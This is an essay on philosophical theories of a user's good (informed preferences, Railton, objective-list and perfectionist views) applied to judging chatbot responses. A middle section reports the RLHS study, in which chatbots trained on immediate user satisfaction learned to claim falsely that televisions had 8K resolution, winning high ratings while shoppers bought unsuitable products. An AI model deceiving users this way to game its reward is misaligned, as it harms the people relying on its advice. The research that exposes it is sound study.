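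Gârbacea considers the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn from, and replies that some, such as a liking for a certain style, are fairly stable, while others, such as tolerance for risk, properly vary with context. Better models can track both kinds. This is a sensible reply to a worry about prediction, but perfectly predicting what the novelist would say on Monday, on Tuesday and in June would still not settle which of those preferences to act on.

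The defender's best answer is to let the user settle it. People have preferences about their own preferences, as Gârbacea notes of those who would rather not be trapped in a filter bubble, where they see only what they already agree with. The novelist might say, "If I reach for praise, give me the criticism anyway." The novelist wants this, so the defender can give it priority without relying on anyone else's idea of a good review. If a user has no such preference, the defender can say that each review is better by one of the user's preferences and that there is no further fact about which is better overall. That seems reasonable for many requests.

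It is harder to explain why the preference about preferences should take priority. If it takes priority because the user holds it more firmly, then so does a firmly held mistake. If it takes priority because the novelist formed it calmly, knowing their own weakness for praise, then it does so because it rests on knowledge and reflection, and the defender has moved towards the informed-preference view.

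The insulin user's preferences may not conflict. They want encouragement, say so beforehand, choose the encouraging response and would tell the chatbot to go by that choice, all because they do not know what an unadjusted dose can do. They might judge the response differently later, but only if they connect what happened with the advice. If they faint and blame the heat, they may still think well of the response. A defender of the view can say that it was therefore the better response for them all along, but then whether the advice was good depends on whether the user works out why they fainted.

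## The view that quality is what the user would prefer if informed

On the informed-preference view, if the insulin user would have wanted the warning once informed, the encouraging response was worse for them, even if they blame the heat for their fainting and never learn that they were wrong.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton (1986) developed a version of this view in *Moral Realism* as part of a larger theory of ethics, and philosophers still argue about it. He starts with a person's ordinary wants, which he compares to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of the properties of both the sugar and that person's tongue, and what attracts someone likewise depends on both the thing and the person. But Railton doesn't think that wanting something is enough to make it good for the person, because people often want things out of ignorance or confusion and later regret pursuing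 them.

Railton therefore imagines an improved version of a person, A. This version, which he calls A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and surroundings, and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. Something is good for A if A+, imagining being in A's actual position, would want A to want it.

In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He craves a glass of milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even help with his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows all this and how unpleasant Lonnie would find the fluids, but he would still want to drink them if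 he were in Lonnie's place. So the fluids are good for Lonnie, rather than the milk.

Railton asks what A+ would want for A rather than for himself, because the two can differ. A+ already has all the information and has no use for more, but he may well want A to have more. This distinction matters for chatbots because much of a response's value lies in telling the reader something new. A fully informed version of the insulin user would learn nothing from the cautious response and might find it tedious. On this view, the better response is the one that version would want the actual, uninformed user to read.

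The informed user, Railton's A+, would also rank the options, so a user's actual preference can be closer to or further from the best one. Railton allows for ties, so if the informed user would be equally happy with either of two wedding toasts, neither is better for that user.

### Being wrong by one's own standard

Tad, another traveller in the same condition, wants clear fluids and drinks them. He perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton explains that Tad's wants matched his interests better than Lonnie's did, perhaps by luck or because Tad knew how to treat dehydration. Even if Lonnie had convinced himself that milk was exactly what he needed, he would have felt just as bad after drinking it.

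Lonnie can be wrong about what is good for him even if subjectivism is true, so his case is not a counterexample to it. What is good for him can depend on the attitudes he would have if he knew more, rather than the ones he has now. Lonnie wants milk, but if he knew more, he would want himself to drink clear fluids. He can be mistaken about what he would want, just as Plato's dinner guest can be mistaken about how much he will enjoy the meal.

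When a doctor, a friend or a chatbot corrects a user, they aren't necessarily applying a standard from outside the user's own attitudes. To refute this kind of subjectivism, one would need a case in which something was good for a user who, fully informed and reasoning well, still did not want it.

It is less clear whether Railton himself is a subjectivist. He thinks certain facts about Lonnie and his circumstances make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus wants them for Lonnie because he knows those facts. Railton denies that the fluids are good for Lonnie because Lonnie-Plus would want them. He compares this to radioactive decay. If a perfectly informed physicist puts the chance of a particular rate of decay in a sample of uranium at one in five, that is because the laws of physics, not the physicist's judgement, make it one in five.

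However, the facts Railton has in mind include Lonnie's present tastes and his ability to acquire new ones, as well as medical facts. They matter because of what Lonnie would want for himself in light of them. On this account, the fluids would not be good for an equally dehydrated traveller whose fully informed self did not care at all about recovering. Lonnie's psychology therefore helps determine what is good for him, even if Railton prefers to call the result objective. A subjectivist can accept Railton's definition and add that the informed desire makes the thing good.

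### Asking people after they know the result

A personalised reward model learns r_u from the choices a user actually makes. On the informed-preference view, developers would want the choices that the user's informed self would make on the user's behalf, which nobody can collect directly. Developers can partly approximate them by waiting until users have seen the results of a response before asking for their preferences. *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) describes how, on Railton's theory, Lonnie might happen to drink clear fluids one day, feel better, and gradually come to want them whenever he feels ill. But people usually compare chatbot responses as soon as they have read them, before the advice has had any effect.

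Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to fix this with a method they call Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. Before an evaluator judges a conversation, a language model simulates what the user would do next and how it would turn out, and the evaluator sees the result. The method depends on a distinction between two ways of estimating how well things will go for the user. Both start from the same measure of utility:

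U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step *t* after the conversation, aₜ is what the user does then, and θ is the user's preferences. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count for less. The foresight value of a conversation is the utility the user expects, given their beliefs when it ends. The hindsight value is the utility a separate model of the world predicts, using information that the chatbot's answer could not have influenced.

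Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying one with 8K is worth 1 to them, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Television A lacks 8K. If the chatbot says that A has it, and the shopper becomes 90% sure, the foresight value of buying A is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot honestly says that A lacks 8K, the shopper buys nothing, which is worth 0 on both measures. The lie therefore earns a higher reward than the honest answer in training on foresight, but a lower one in training on hindsight. Training on hindsight still favors the honest answer if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate, because exaggerating what the television can do doesn't improve the simulated outcome.

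The main experiment was a shopping task much like this one. Each conversation was about three products of one type, such as televisions or laptops, and each product had a price and eight features. The chatbot had the full list, and the shopper had to ask it for details. The shopper then chose one product or none. Liang and colleagues gave a score of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet the shopper's requirement. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If the shopper needed an 8K television and paid $1,250 for one when the cheapest cost $1,000, the score was 0.8.

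Liang and colleagues trained shopping chatbots using a large language model to play the shopper, judge the conversations and simulate the outcomes. When they trained a chatbot on judgements made straight after the conversation, its average satisfaction rating rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its average utility fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of the simulated shoppers must have bought something that failed their requirement. On average, the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. When the judge learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the conversation, the trained chatbot's average rating was only 0.41, but its average utility rose to 0.18. In one pair of conversations where no product had 8K resolution, the first chatbot claimed that two products did, and the second told the shopper that none did.

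Utility still reached 0.12 when the small model that served as the chatbot also simulated the outcomes, so the simulations did not have to come from a stronger model. Training on immediate judgements also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in two other tasks, recommending restaurants and recommending online courses.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to play the shopper and assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

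| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the result, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, so the first row of the table alone gives no reason to prefer either one. For the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, satisfaction at that point did not correlate significantly with utility.

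This is good evidence that people can be satisfied with advice that fails them by their own standard, but it isn't evidence for any standard beyond that, so a subjectivist can accept all the results. Liang and colleagues call their measure "true utility", but it covers only whether the product meets the shopper's stated requirement and how low the price is. If a shopper insists on 8K for a bedroom too small for anyone to notice the difference, an 8K television still gets full marks. In the human study, the researchers even assigned the requirements instead of using the participants' own.

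The method also corrects less than Railton's A+ would. The user's beliefs change between foresight and hindsight, but their preferences, θ, stay the same. For Railton, learning more can also change what a person wants for its own sake, as when someone hears a kind of music for the first time and comes to love it. In the human study, people who bought nothing also learned nothing new, so if the chatbot had wrongly discouraged a shopper from buying a suitable television, the shopper would never have found out.

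Harms that appear late are another difficulty. Liang and colleagues prove that the longer the period evaluators can look back on, the closer their choices come to the ones they would make with unlimited hindsight. If the reward at each step can vary by 1 point, the error after N steps is at most γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, this limit is 3.1 points after ten steps and less than 0.05 after fifty. A few steps are enough for a television, but the consequences that matter most in advice about diet or a career may come years later, and the discount makes them count for little even if the simulation reaches them.

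The chatbots were versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, small models from 2023 and 2024. Far more capable models might react differently to the same training, so the effects may be larger or smaller in them. But whatever the model's size, there is an incentive to raise a user's expectations wherever evaluators have to guess at an outcome and the chatbot can influence the guess.

### Could anyone be fully informed?

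Choosing between ways of life requires far more information than buying a television, and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubts that one person could have all of it. To judge whether a life would be good for them, a person needs to know what it would be like to live it. But that depends on the character they would have while living it, and different lives call for characters that can't be combined in one person.

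Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to enter a monastery or take a job in finance. Knowing monastic life firsthand may require a faith that nobody could keep while also knowing the thrill of a successful trade firsthand. Living one life after the other and comparing the memories doesn't help much, because a monk who has become a trader remembers the monastery as a trader would. Zhuang is inclined to agree with Rosati, and with David Sobel's related argument that Railton's account neglects psychological and cultural limits on how far lives can be compared.

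Railton had anticipated part of this. He points out that we often know quite definitely how a person's wants would change if they learned one particular thing. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. Perhaps one could reach full information through a long series of such changes. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the changes does not affect the result, which he calls a big "if".

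The order in which a user learns the facts could matter even in the fasting case. A user who first reads a vivid description of a hypoglycaemic seizure might refuse to consider fasting, while one who first reads how doctors adjust the dose might want to try it under supervision. Both could end up knowing the same facts but wanting different things. Still, both would want the warning in the cautious response, and that is usually all a developer needs to know to choose between two responses. Rosati's objection is much more serious for "Should I become a monk?" than for "Should I start fasting to lose weight?", and the first question may have no best response.

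### Why should the informed preference count?

David Enoch asks a more basic question in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which is why subjectivists should give informed preferences more weight than actual ones. We usually trust informed judgements over ignorant ones because they are more likely to be right, just as a cook relies on a working oven thermometer instead of a broken one because it better measures the oven's actual temperature. Someone who thinks that things are good independently of our attitudes can defend informed preferences in the same way, as better detectors of what is good. A subjectivist can't, because on subjectivism there is nothing to detect until somebody favours something. Subjectivists therefore need another reason to give preferences that a user doesn't have more weight than the ones they do have. They could say that the informed version gives more believable answers in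 cases like Lonnie's, but Enoch considers that ad hoc, since it changes the theory to fit the cases without explaining why the change should be part of it.

Sobel answers in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that the purpose of information is to let a person respond to an option as it really is. Lonnie wants the milk because he thinks it will settle his stomach, but it won't. His attitude is about the actual milk only once he knows what the milk is like. Informing him requires facts about milk and stomachs, but no independent facts about what is good.

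Railton makes an observation that supports Sobel. People usually wonder whether something they want is really good for them because they suspect that they know too little about it, or that one or two striking features have captivated them. They would worry less if they found out that they would still want it with full information, and more if they found out that they wouldn't. People therefore already apply the informed standard to their own wants, and philosophers did not introduce it to rescue a theory.

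Sobel's answer seems right about missing facts, but it does less to justify imagining the user improved in other ways. An impatient reader can have a perfectly accurate idea of a long answer and still not want to read it. Someone who says that this reader would want the long answer if they were more patient has to explain why patience should count, and the explanation can't be that patience gives the reader a more accurate idea of the answer.

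### David and the music festival

Zhuang argues that Railton's account has trouble with things that are good for a person in themselves, not as a means to something else. Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because they restore his health. But suppose David, who is also miserable in a foreign country, feels like turning on the radio, although only boring news is on. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his flat. Would a fully informed David want his uninformed self to go?

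Zhuang considers the possible answers and finds a problem with each. If only the informed David can tell, Zhuang argues, the account rests on a personal desire that it doesn't explain, and it comes close to saying that what is good for David is what David thinks is good for him. If we can tell because David is already a fan of music, then what is good for him depends on his existing desires. This is not the objective account that Railton wanted, and it leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it. If we can tell because David would become a fan once he was fully informed, the actual David may still feel nothing for music, and it seems odd to say that a festival he won't enjoy is good for him.

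This objection can be partly answered. Even if we can't tell what David would want, there may still be a fact about it, just as there was a fact about the uranium before anyone measured it. Zhuang expects this reply and objects that the fact would still consist of unexplained desires. That is a problem for Railton, who hopes to reduce value to natural facts that are independent of anyone's opinion, but not for a subjectivist, who doesn't claim to explain what is good for David without mentioning his desires.

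The last answer is also less odd than Zhuang makes it seem. David's informed self, A+, is choosing for the actual David, with the tastes he has and those he can acquire. If David would feel nothing at the festival and go home early, A+ would know this and would not send him. But if he would be won over by the second song, it no longer seems strange to say that the festival is good for him, even though he doesn't care about music yet.

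So the informed-preference view still works as a standard for judging responses, though perhaps not as the reduction of value to natural facts that Railton hoped for. Railton accepts one unwelcome consequence of the view. Because what is good for a person depends entirely on that person's makeup, some people could have interests in things that the rest of us find repulsive. He would rather say that such things are morally or aesthetically bad than insist that they could never be good for anyone.

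### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading developers have published standards for how their models should treat users, and both expect more than giving users whatever they like in the moment. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to shape its model's values in training. The document distinguishes a user's immediate desires from their final goals. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. Claude should also give weight to the user's "long-term flourishing" and avoid flattery.

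The passage closest to Railton is about users who come to depend on Claude. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", which fits the informed-preference view. A user who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, in which case Claude can simply supply it. It would be different if the user had said that they wanted to improve their own skills.

But under a second test Anthropic uses, Claude should not encourage reliance that "isn't in the person's genuine interest", and it may infer this even when the user hasn't expressed a wish about it. Talk of genuine interests and flourishing fits the needs-and-circumstances view at least as well as this one. To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude is supposed to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about what it means to be good for someone, which includes the lessons that flattery and isolation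 are harmful and that moralising is disrespectful. This wisdom comes from what people in general have learned, not from what the particular user would endorse.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announces the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company's description of the main aim as "helping people pursue what matters to them", which makes the user's own concerns the standard.

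The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on the difference between wanting something now and wanting it on reflection. OpenAI tells its model to consider both what the user appears to want immediately and how they might react to relevant information, consequences they have overlooked, or a chance to think more carefully. A user might, for instance, later regret sending an angry email. This is very close to Railton's A+. OpenAI then adds a restriction that Railton's definition lacks. The model may raise these considerations, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

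The restriction is about who decides, so it is compatible with any view about which decision would be best. It also has a practical basis, since a chatbot has to guess from a few messages, whereas Lonnie-Plus knows everything about Lonnie. If the chatbot acted on its guess without asking, the user could not correct it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes how the Spec handles a user comparing job offers. The model may assume that the user still cares about predictable hours, because they said so earlier, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user change it.

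OpenAI follows users' actual preferences on some matters. Infobae reports that the company removed most of its detailed style rules on the grounds that style should suit each user's preferences. Objectivity is a firmer default. A user can explicitly ask for an answer from a particular political perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because the user seems likely to welcome it.

The user's actual preference also takes priority when their instructions conflict over time. If a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model checks whether they want it despite the earlier instruction, and orders it if they do. thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly, and the novelist who asked for criticism even if they later sought praise would probably agree.

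Before the October revision, OpenAI also committed, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, to optimising responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The quoted phrase implies that people can choose to spend time with a chatbot without benefiting from it, which is inconsistent with the view that whatever people choose benefits them. It does not specify whether the time fails to benefit users because they would regret it on reflection or because it is bad for them whether or not they would regret it.

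Overall, OpenAI's wording is closer to the informed-preference view, while Anthropic's combines that view with the needs-and-circumstances view. The two views rarely conflict in conversations, because people who think carefully about what they need usually want it. But a lonely user might come to talk only to Claude, read widely about isolation, think it over for a month, and still prefer things that way. If the isolation is nevertheless bad for them, their reliance on Claude passes Anthropic's test of whether the user would endorse it on reflection but fails its test of whether it is good for them.

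## The view that quality depends on the user's needs and circumstances

On the needs-and-circumstances view, isolation can be bad for the lonely user even though they endorse it on reflection. If it is, a response that makes it easier for them to see other people is better for them than one that only provides company.

The best argument for this view starts from people who know the facts and don't care. Suppose a man with severe depression asks a chatbot whether to bother with his blood-pressure tablets. He understands what a stroke is and how much the tablets reduce his risk of one, but he would rather not take them because nothing about his own future matters to him. Most people would say that recovery would still be good for him and that his illness has made him indifferent to his own good.

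A defender of the informed-preference view can answer that depression distorts what people expect to enjoy, so the man is missing facts after all. That is probably true in many real cases. But if he has the facts right and is simply indifferent, the defender has to appeal to the preferences he would have if he recovered, and then answer Enoch's question of why those should count for more. An objectivist can answer that the man would see what is good for him more clearly if he recovered.

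The way people make decisions also gives the view some support. A user who asks whether to start fasting wants to hear about insulin, meals and weight, and would be puzzled by an answer about their own preferences. In *Grounds of Goodness*, Fix compares this to deciding whether to eat something. People examine the food because believing it is edible or swallowing it cannot make it edible. A subjectivist can reply that people examine the food or the fasting because their preferences depend on what each is like.

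### Lists and capacities

According to an objective-list theory, several things are good for people whether or not they want them, such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and enjoyment. *The Elements of Well-Being* helps to explain why enjoyment is not the only item. The essay describes someone who is satisfied because he believes he has good friends, knows a lot about science and history, and has created things of lasting value. He could be wrong about all of it and feel just as satisfied. A desire theorist can also explain what he lacks, since he wanted real friends and not the belief that he had them. The two theories disagree about whether friendship would be good for someone who never wanted it.

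Perfectionism is one account of what the items on the list have in common. Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity* describes its simplest form as the view that people's lives go well when, and because, they realise their capacities. Richard Kraut defends a version called developmentalism. According to a review of his book *What is Good and Why* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kraut holds that something is good for a person in itself if it is part of human flourishing or produces it. Flourishing consists in the "maturation and exercise of certain cognitive, social, affective, and physical skills".

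Neither theory has to recommend the same life to everyone. Kraut (2013), in *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being*, responds to L. W. Sumner, who thinks a theory of well-being must not rank some kinds of human life above others. Kraut rejects this rule but agrees that many kinds of life are good. He argues that if we make the list broad enough to cover them all, we will find that they share the flourishing of natural capacities. A monk and a trader could both live well by developing different capacities.

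Fix gives the most precise account of how what is good can vary without being a matter of opinion. He holds that a thing is good for an animal in some way to the extent that, and because, it helps the animal develop or exercise at least one of the capacities characteristic of its kind, and bad to the extent that it hinders this. Belladonna nourishes rabbits because they can digest it, but it poisons people, who can't. Its toxicity to people depends on how the plant affects the human body, so it would poison them even if everyone thought it was delicious.

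This explains differences between species, but a developer must choose responses for individual people. Fix follows philosophers inspired by Aristotle and Kant in putting the kind first and understanding individuals in relation to it. One can extend his account by noting that people share capacities but differ in how far they have developed them, which ones illness has damaged, and what their surroundings provide. The insulin user needs steady blood sugar, as everyone does, but their body can't maintain it unaided. Similarly, a good explanation of fractions develops a nine-year-old's understanding but not a mathematician's.

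A person's aims also affect what is good for them. In one of Fix's examples, veal is edible for a committed vegetarian, but eating it would be bad for them overall because it would interfere with the exercise of their will. Fix also observes that far more careers would be good for a person than they could ever pursue, so a person is usually free to choose a good option but not required to. A developer could accept this account and still let users decide what sort of wedding toast they want.

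The hardest question for perfectionists is which capacities count. People also have capacities for deceit and revenge, and the word "certain" in the definition of developmentalism shows that Kraut selects among them. Gilabert finds very serious problems in the idea of human nature and proposes that perfectionists rely instead on valuable capacities, whether or not these are unique to human beings. But perfectionists then need to explain what makes a capacity valuable without appealing to anyone's attitudes.

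Fix also reports colleagues' objection that properties like these are not normative, meaning they don't bear on what anyone should do. He replies that they raise the same philosophical puzzles as moral properties. For instance, a complete physical description of the world could leave them out. That may show that "good for" is as mysterious as "right", but it doesn't give the depressed man a reason to care about his tablets.

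### Judging advice against a person's circumstances

Whatever the right theory, researchers can often assess how well a response serves someone without asking whether the person likes it. One method is to describe the person to a judge, as Kempermann and colleagues did in the study that included the weight-loss advice. They used Reddit posts to prepare 48 questions about health and money that anyone might ask, such as how to choose between paying off debt and investing. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each client's profile covered 14 factors, including age, income, debt, health, family situation and religion. None of the 14 was a taste or a preference, although religion comes close.

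GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's model o3 then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. The answers scored about 5, or "safe", for a generic user. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", in both health and finance. For clients of medium vulnerability, the score was about a point lower than the generic one in health and nearly the same in finance. For the least vulnerable clients, it was between 5 and 6.

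The judge could take off one point for high vulnerability, which might account for about half of the two-point drop. Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. The three chatbots date from 2025. Current models are much more capable and may be better at asking about a user's situation. But whatever the model, if someone with large savings and someone with none both ask whether to invest or pay off debt, the same answer will probably suit one of them better.

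The researchers also tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. They added one, three or five facts to each question and collected new answers. For highly vulnerable clients, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user. The results did not differ significantly between the facts professionals considered most relevant and the facts chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. On average, the two groups' top five shared 4.5 facts for health questions and 3.75 for financial ones. Users therefore seem to have a good idea of which facts about them matter, but they may not know what follows from those facts.

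### Novices and experts

Education researchers can test what people have learned instead of relying on a judge's rating. They have found an "expertise reversal effect", in which support that helps novices can hold back people who already know the subject. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes a 2010 experiment by Oksa and colleagues with extracts from Shakespeare's plays. Some readers received only the original text, while others also received a line-by-line modern translation with explanations. Novices learned more with the translation, but Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone.

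The usual explanation is that people can attend to only a few new things at once. The translation saves a novice from puzzling out every phrase. An expert already knows what the phrases mean, so the translation only adds text to read and compare with what they remember.

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod combined 60 studies of the effect in a 2025 meta-analysis. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned less with high support, by 0.428. If test scores follow a bell curve, the average novice with high support did better than about 69% of novices with low support, and the average expert with low support did better than about 67% of experts with high support.

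The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. The eLearning Coach's *Novice Versus Expert Design Strategies* adds that helping novices made more difference than withholding help from experts. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* cites an exception to the pattern, a study in which worked examples (problems set out with their full solutions) were particularly good at teaching mathematical argument to students who already knew more.

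Learning and the Brain contrasts this effect with learning styles, the theory that teachers should give "visual learners" pictures and "auditory learners" speech. Research has discredited this popular theory. Tailoring teaching to what students already know, rather than to their supposed style, helps them learn. A student who asks for diagrams because they believe they are a visual learner can be wrong about why diagrams would help.

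Researchers have begun to test AI explanations in the same way. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read summaries of medical research. Each person first read three summaries written by experts. For three other studies, they then asked a chatbot at least three questions and read a summary tailored to those questions. Readers scored higher on comprehension questions after the tailored summaries. However, the expert-written summaries always came first, and asking questions may itself have taught readers something, so the tailoring may explain only part of the difference.

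Tests of learning can also show that people's impressions are wrong. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), a study of AI tutoring for learners with little prior knowledge, participants rated explanations of the correct answer as more effective than just seeing the answer, but the explanations did not reliably improve their learning. AI judges can make a similar mistake. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that AI-written explanations that an AI judge rated highly gave people no advantage over learning alone, while short explanations by experts helped those who started out stronger. The judge's criteria did not penalise an explanation for being more complicated than the task. This is also a reason to be cautious about o3's safety ratings, which nobody has compared with what happened to real clients.

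### Criteria written by doctors

Doctors can specify what a medical answer to a particular person should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests AI responses against such specifications. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. One of HealthBench's seven themes is whether a response suits the reader's expertise. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the language and depth should depend on whether the user is a layperson or a health professional.

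Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a response meets and adds up the points. The score is this total divided by the highest possible total, and negative scores count as zero.

In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, a clinician asks about a patient with haemophilia whose joint won't stop bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. A response earns 10 points for immediately telling the clinician to call for emergency help and loses 10 for failing to do so. It earns 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. The graded response mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not advise calling for help. Its total was −3 out of a possible 25, so it scored 0. The dose criterion makes sense because the user is a clinician. If the patient's brother had asked from home, the doctors who wrote the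 criteria would presumably have written different ones.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments and found that doctors disagreed about whether a response met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed much more often when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded (28.0%) than when nothing was uncertain (13.2%) or when the medicine itself was unsettled (13.4%). This is what one would expect if the doctors were trying to work out what the user needed and sometimes knew too little about the user, so their disagreement need not mean that the criteria express their tastes. The evidence is weak, though, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

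The doctors' criteria also have support beyond their own opinions. *Position* (2026) examined the 1,135 criteria in a successor test, HealthBench Professional, and set aside 150 that were not clinical, such as those about formatting or asking for more context. It found that medical guidelines supported about 89% of the remaining 985, which it lowers to 86% to allow for errors, and contradicted 28. But the excluded criteria probably include many of those about suiting a particular reader, so this is little evidence for or against them. *Position* mainly criticizes medical AI research for neglecting the real outcomes of treatment, since a response could meet every criterion and leave the patient no better off.

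### What the measurements take for granted

A subjectivist can accept all these results, as with the drug dose, by saying that safe advice and effective teaching are good for people because people want to stay safe and learn.

The Shakespeare experiment measured how much readers learned, but not whether learning was good for them. Suppose someone reads the plays only for their sound and doesn't want to understand them better. If the translation teaches this reader less, a subjectivist can say they have lost nothing, while an objectivist can say they are missing something worth having, and a test score can't show who is right.

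The same is true of the safety ratings. Suppose the profile of a highly vulnerable client said that he had thought carefully about losing his home and didn't mind. An objectivist would expect the safety rating to stay low if having a home is good for him anyway, whereas a subjectivist would say the loss mattered less, or not at all. The experiment included no such clients, and even if it had, the result would have shown only how o3 applied its instructions.

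The evidence weakens the practical argument for relying on users' preferences, which was that developers have no other way to measure benefit. They have several ways for health, money and teaching, although these are imperfect and someone has to choose to measure safety or learning. When a user wants a wedding toast, the practical argument is as strong as before.

### Goods that leave a person cold

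The most common objection to objectivism is that it can count something as good for a person who doesn't care about it. Suppose a retired engineer with a rare talent for the cello asks a chatbot how to spend her free time. She played for years, knows how good she could become, and has thought about it carefully, but the cello doesn't interest her. The chatbot could suggest that she take it up again or that she join a walking group, which she would enjoy. If developing her greatest talent is good for her, and enjoyment is not what matters, the cello seems to be the better suggestion.

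Many people find it hard to see how her playing would be good for *her*, even if it is good for audiences or simply good music. Philosophers call this the alienation objection, because on the objectivist's account a person can be alienated from her own good. The objection applies even when the person is fully informed, so an objectivist can't reply that she doesn't know what she is missing.

Objectivists can reply that they needn't recommend the cello. If many kinds of life are good, as Kraut argues, the engineer can develop other capacities, and on Fix's account she doesn't have to choose the cello even if it would be good for her. Walking with friends exercises her body and her social skills. Her indifference to the cello is also one of her circumstances. People who feel nothing for an activity usually do it badly and soon stop, and Kraut counts affective skills among those that make up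 flourishing. Playing without feeling would therefore develop fewer of her capacities than it seems to. An objectivist can conclude that the walking group is better for her, partly because of her feelings.

Others accept part of the objection. They hold that something benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and the person also enjoys or values it. Badhwar's *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being* describes well-being as including both happiness and the sense that one's happiness is worth having. For her, a worthwhile life also requires an understanding of the important aspects of one's own life and of human life in general. On this mixed view, neither joyless practice nor happiness based on a delusion is enough for a good life. The view largely answers the cello case, but an objectivist who adopts it can no longer say that the tablets are good for the depressed man even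 if he would never again enjoy or value anything.

A bolder reply is that indifference can itself be a misfortune. The depressed man feels nothing about his friends, his meals or his recovery, yet few people would conclude that these have all stopped being good for him. His case shows that something can be good for a person who feels nothing about it. The objectivist then needs to explain how his indifference differs from the engineer's, and can do so by appealing to capacities. The engineer's indifference closes off one activity but leaves her free to live well in other ways, while the depressed man's keeps him from exercising almost any of his capacities.

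The lonely user is harder to classify. They are calm, function well, and enjoy their conversations with Claude, but they have no interest in other people, and no amount of reflection would change that. An objectivist who thinks friendship is good for everyone has to say that this user's life lacks something important, whether or not a chatbot should try to change it. The user can reply that they have considered friendship carefully and don't miss it.

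## Must what is good for a person rest on that person's attitudes?

The lonely user's reply assumes that what is good for a person must depend on that person's attitudes. Sumner (1995), in *The Subjectivity of Welfare*, argues that it does. If he is right, friendship can't be good for someone who would never care about it, and the needs-and-circumstances view is wrong to allow that it could be.

### Sumner's argument

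Welfare is the value of a life for the person living it. A composer might leave behind wonderful music, and so have a life worth admiring, without having a life that was good for him. In *Authentic Happiness*, a critical study of Sumner's theory, Bognar (2010) explains that Sumner separates welfare from a life's aesthetic and ethical value, and from its perfectionist value, which concerns excellence.

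Welfare is therefore always the welfare of some particular person, a feature that philosophers call its subject-relativity. Sumner's argument starts there:

1. Welfare is subject-relative.
2. An adequate theory of welfare has to explain why.
3. Only the person's own attitudes or concerns can explain it.
4. Objective theories, by definition, can't appeal to those attitudes.
5. So no objective theory of welfare is correct.

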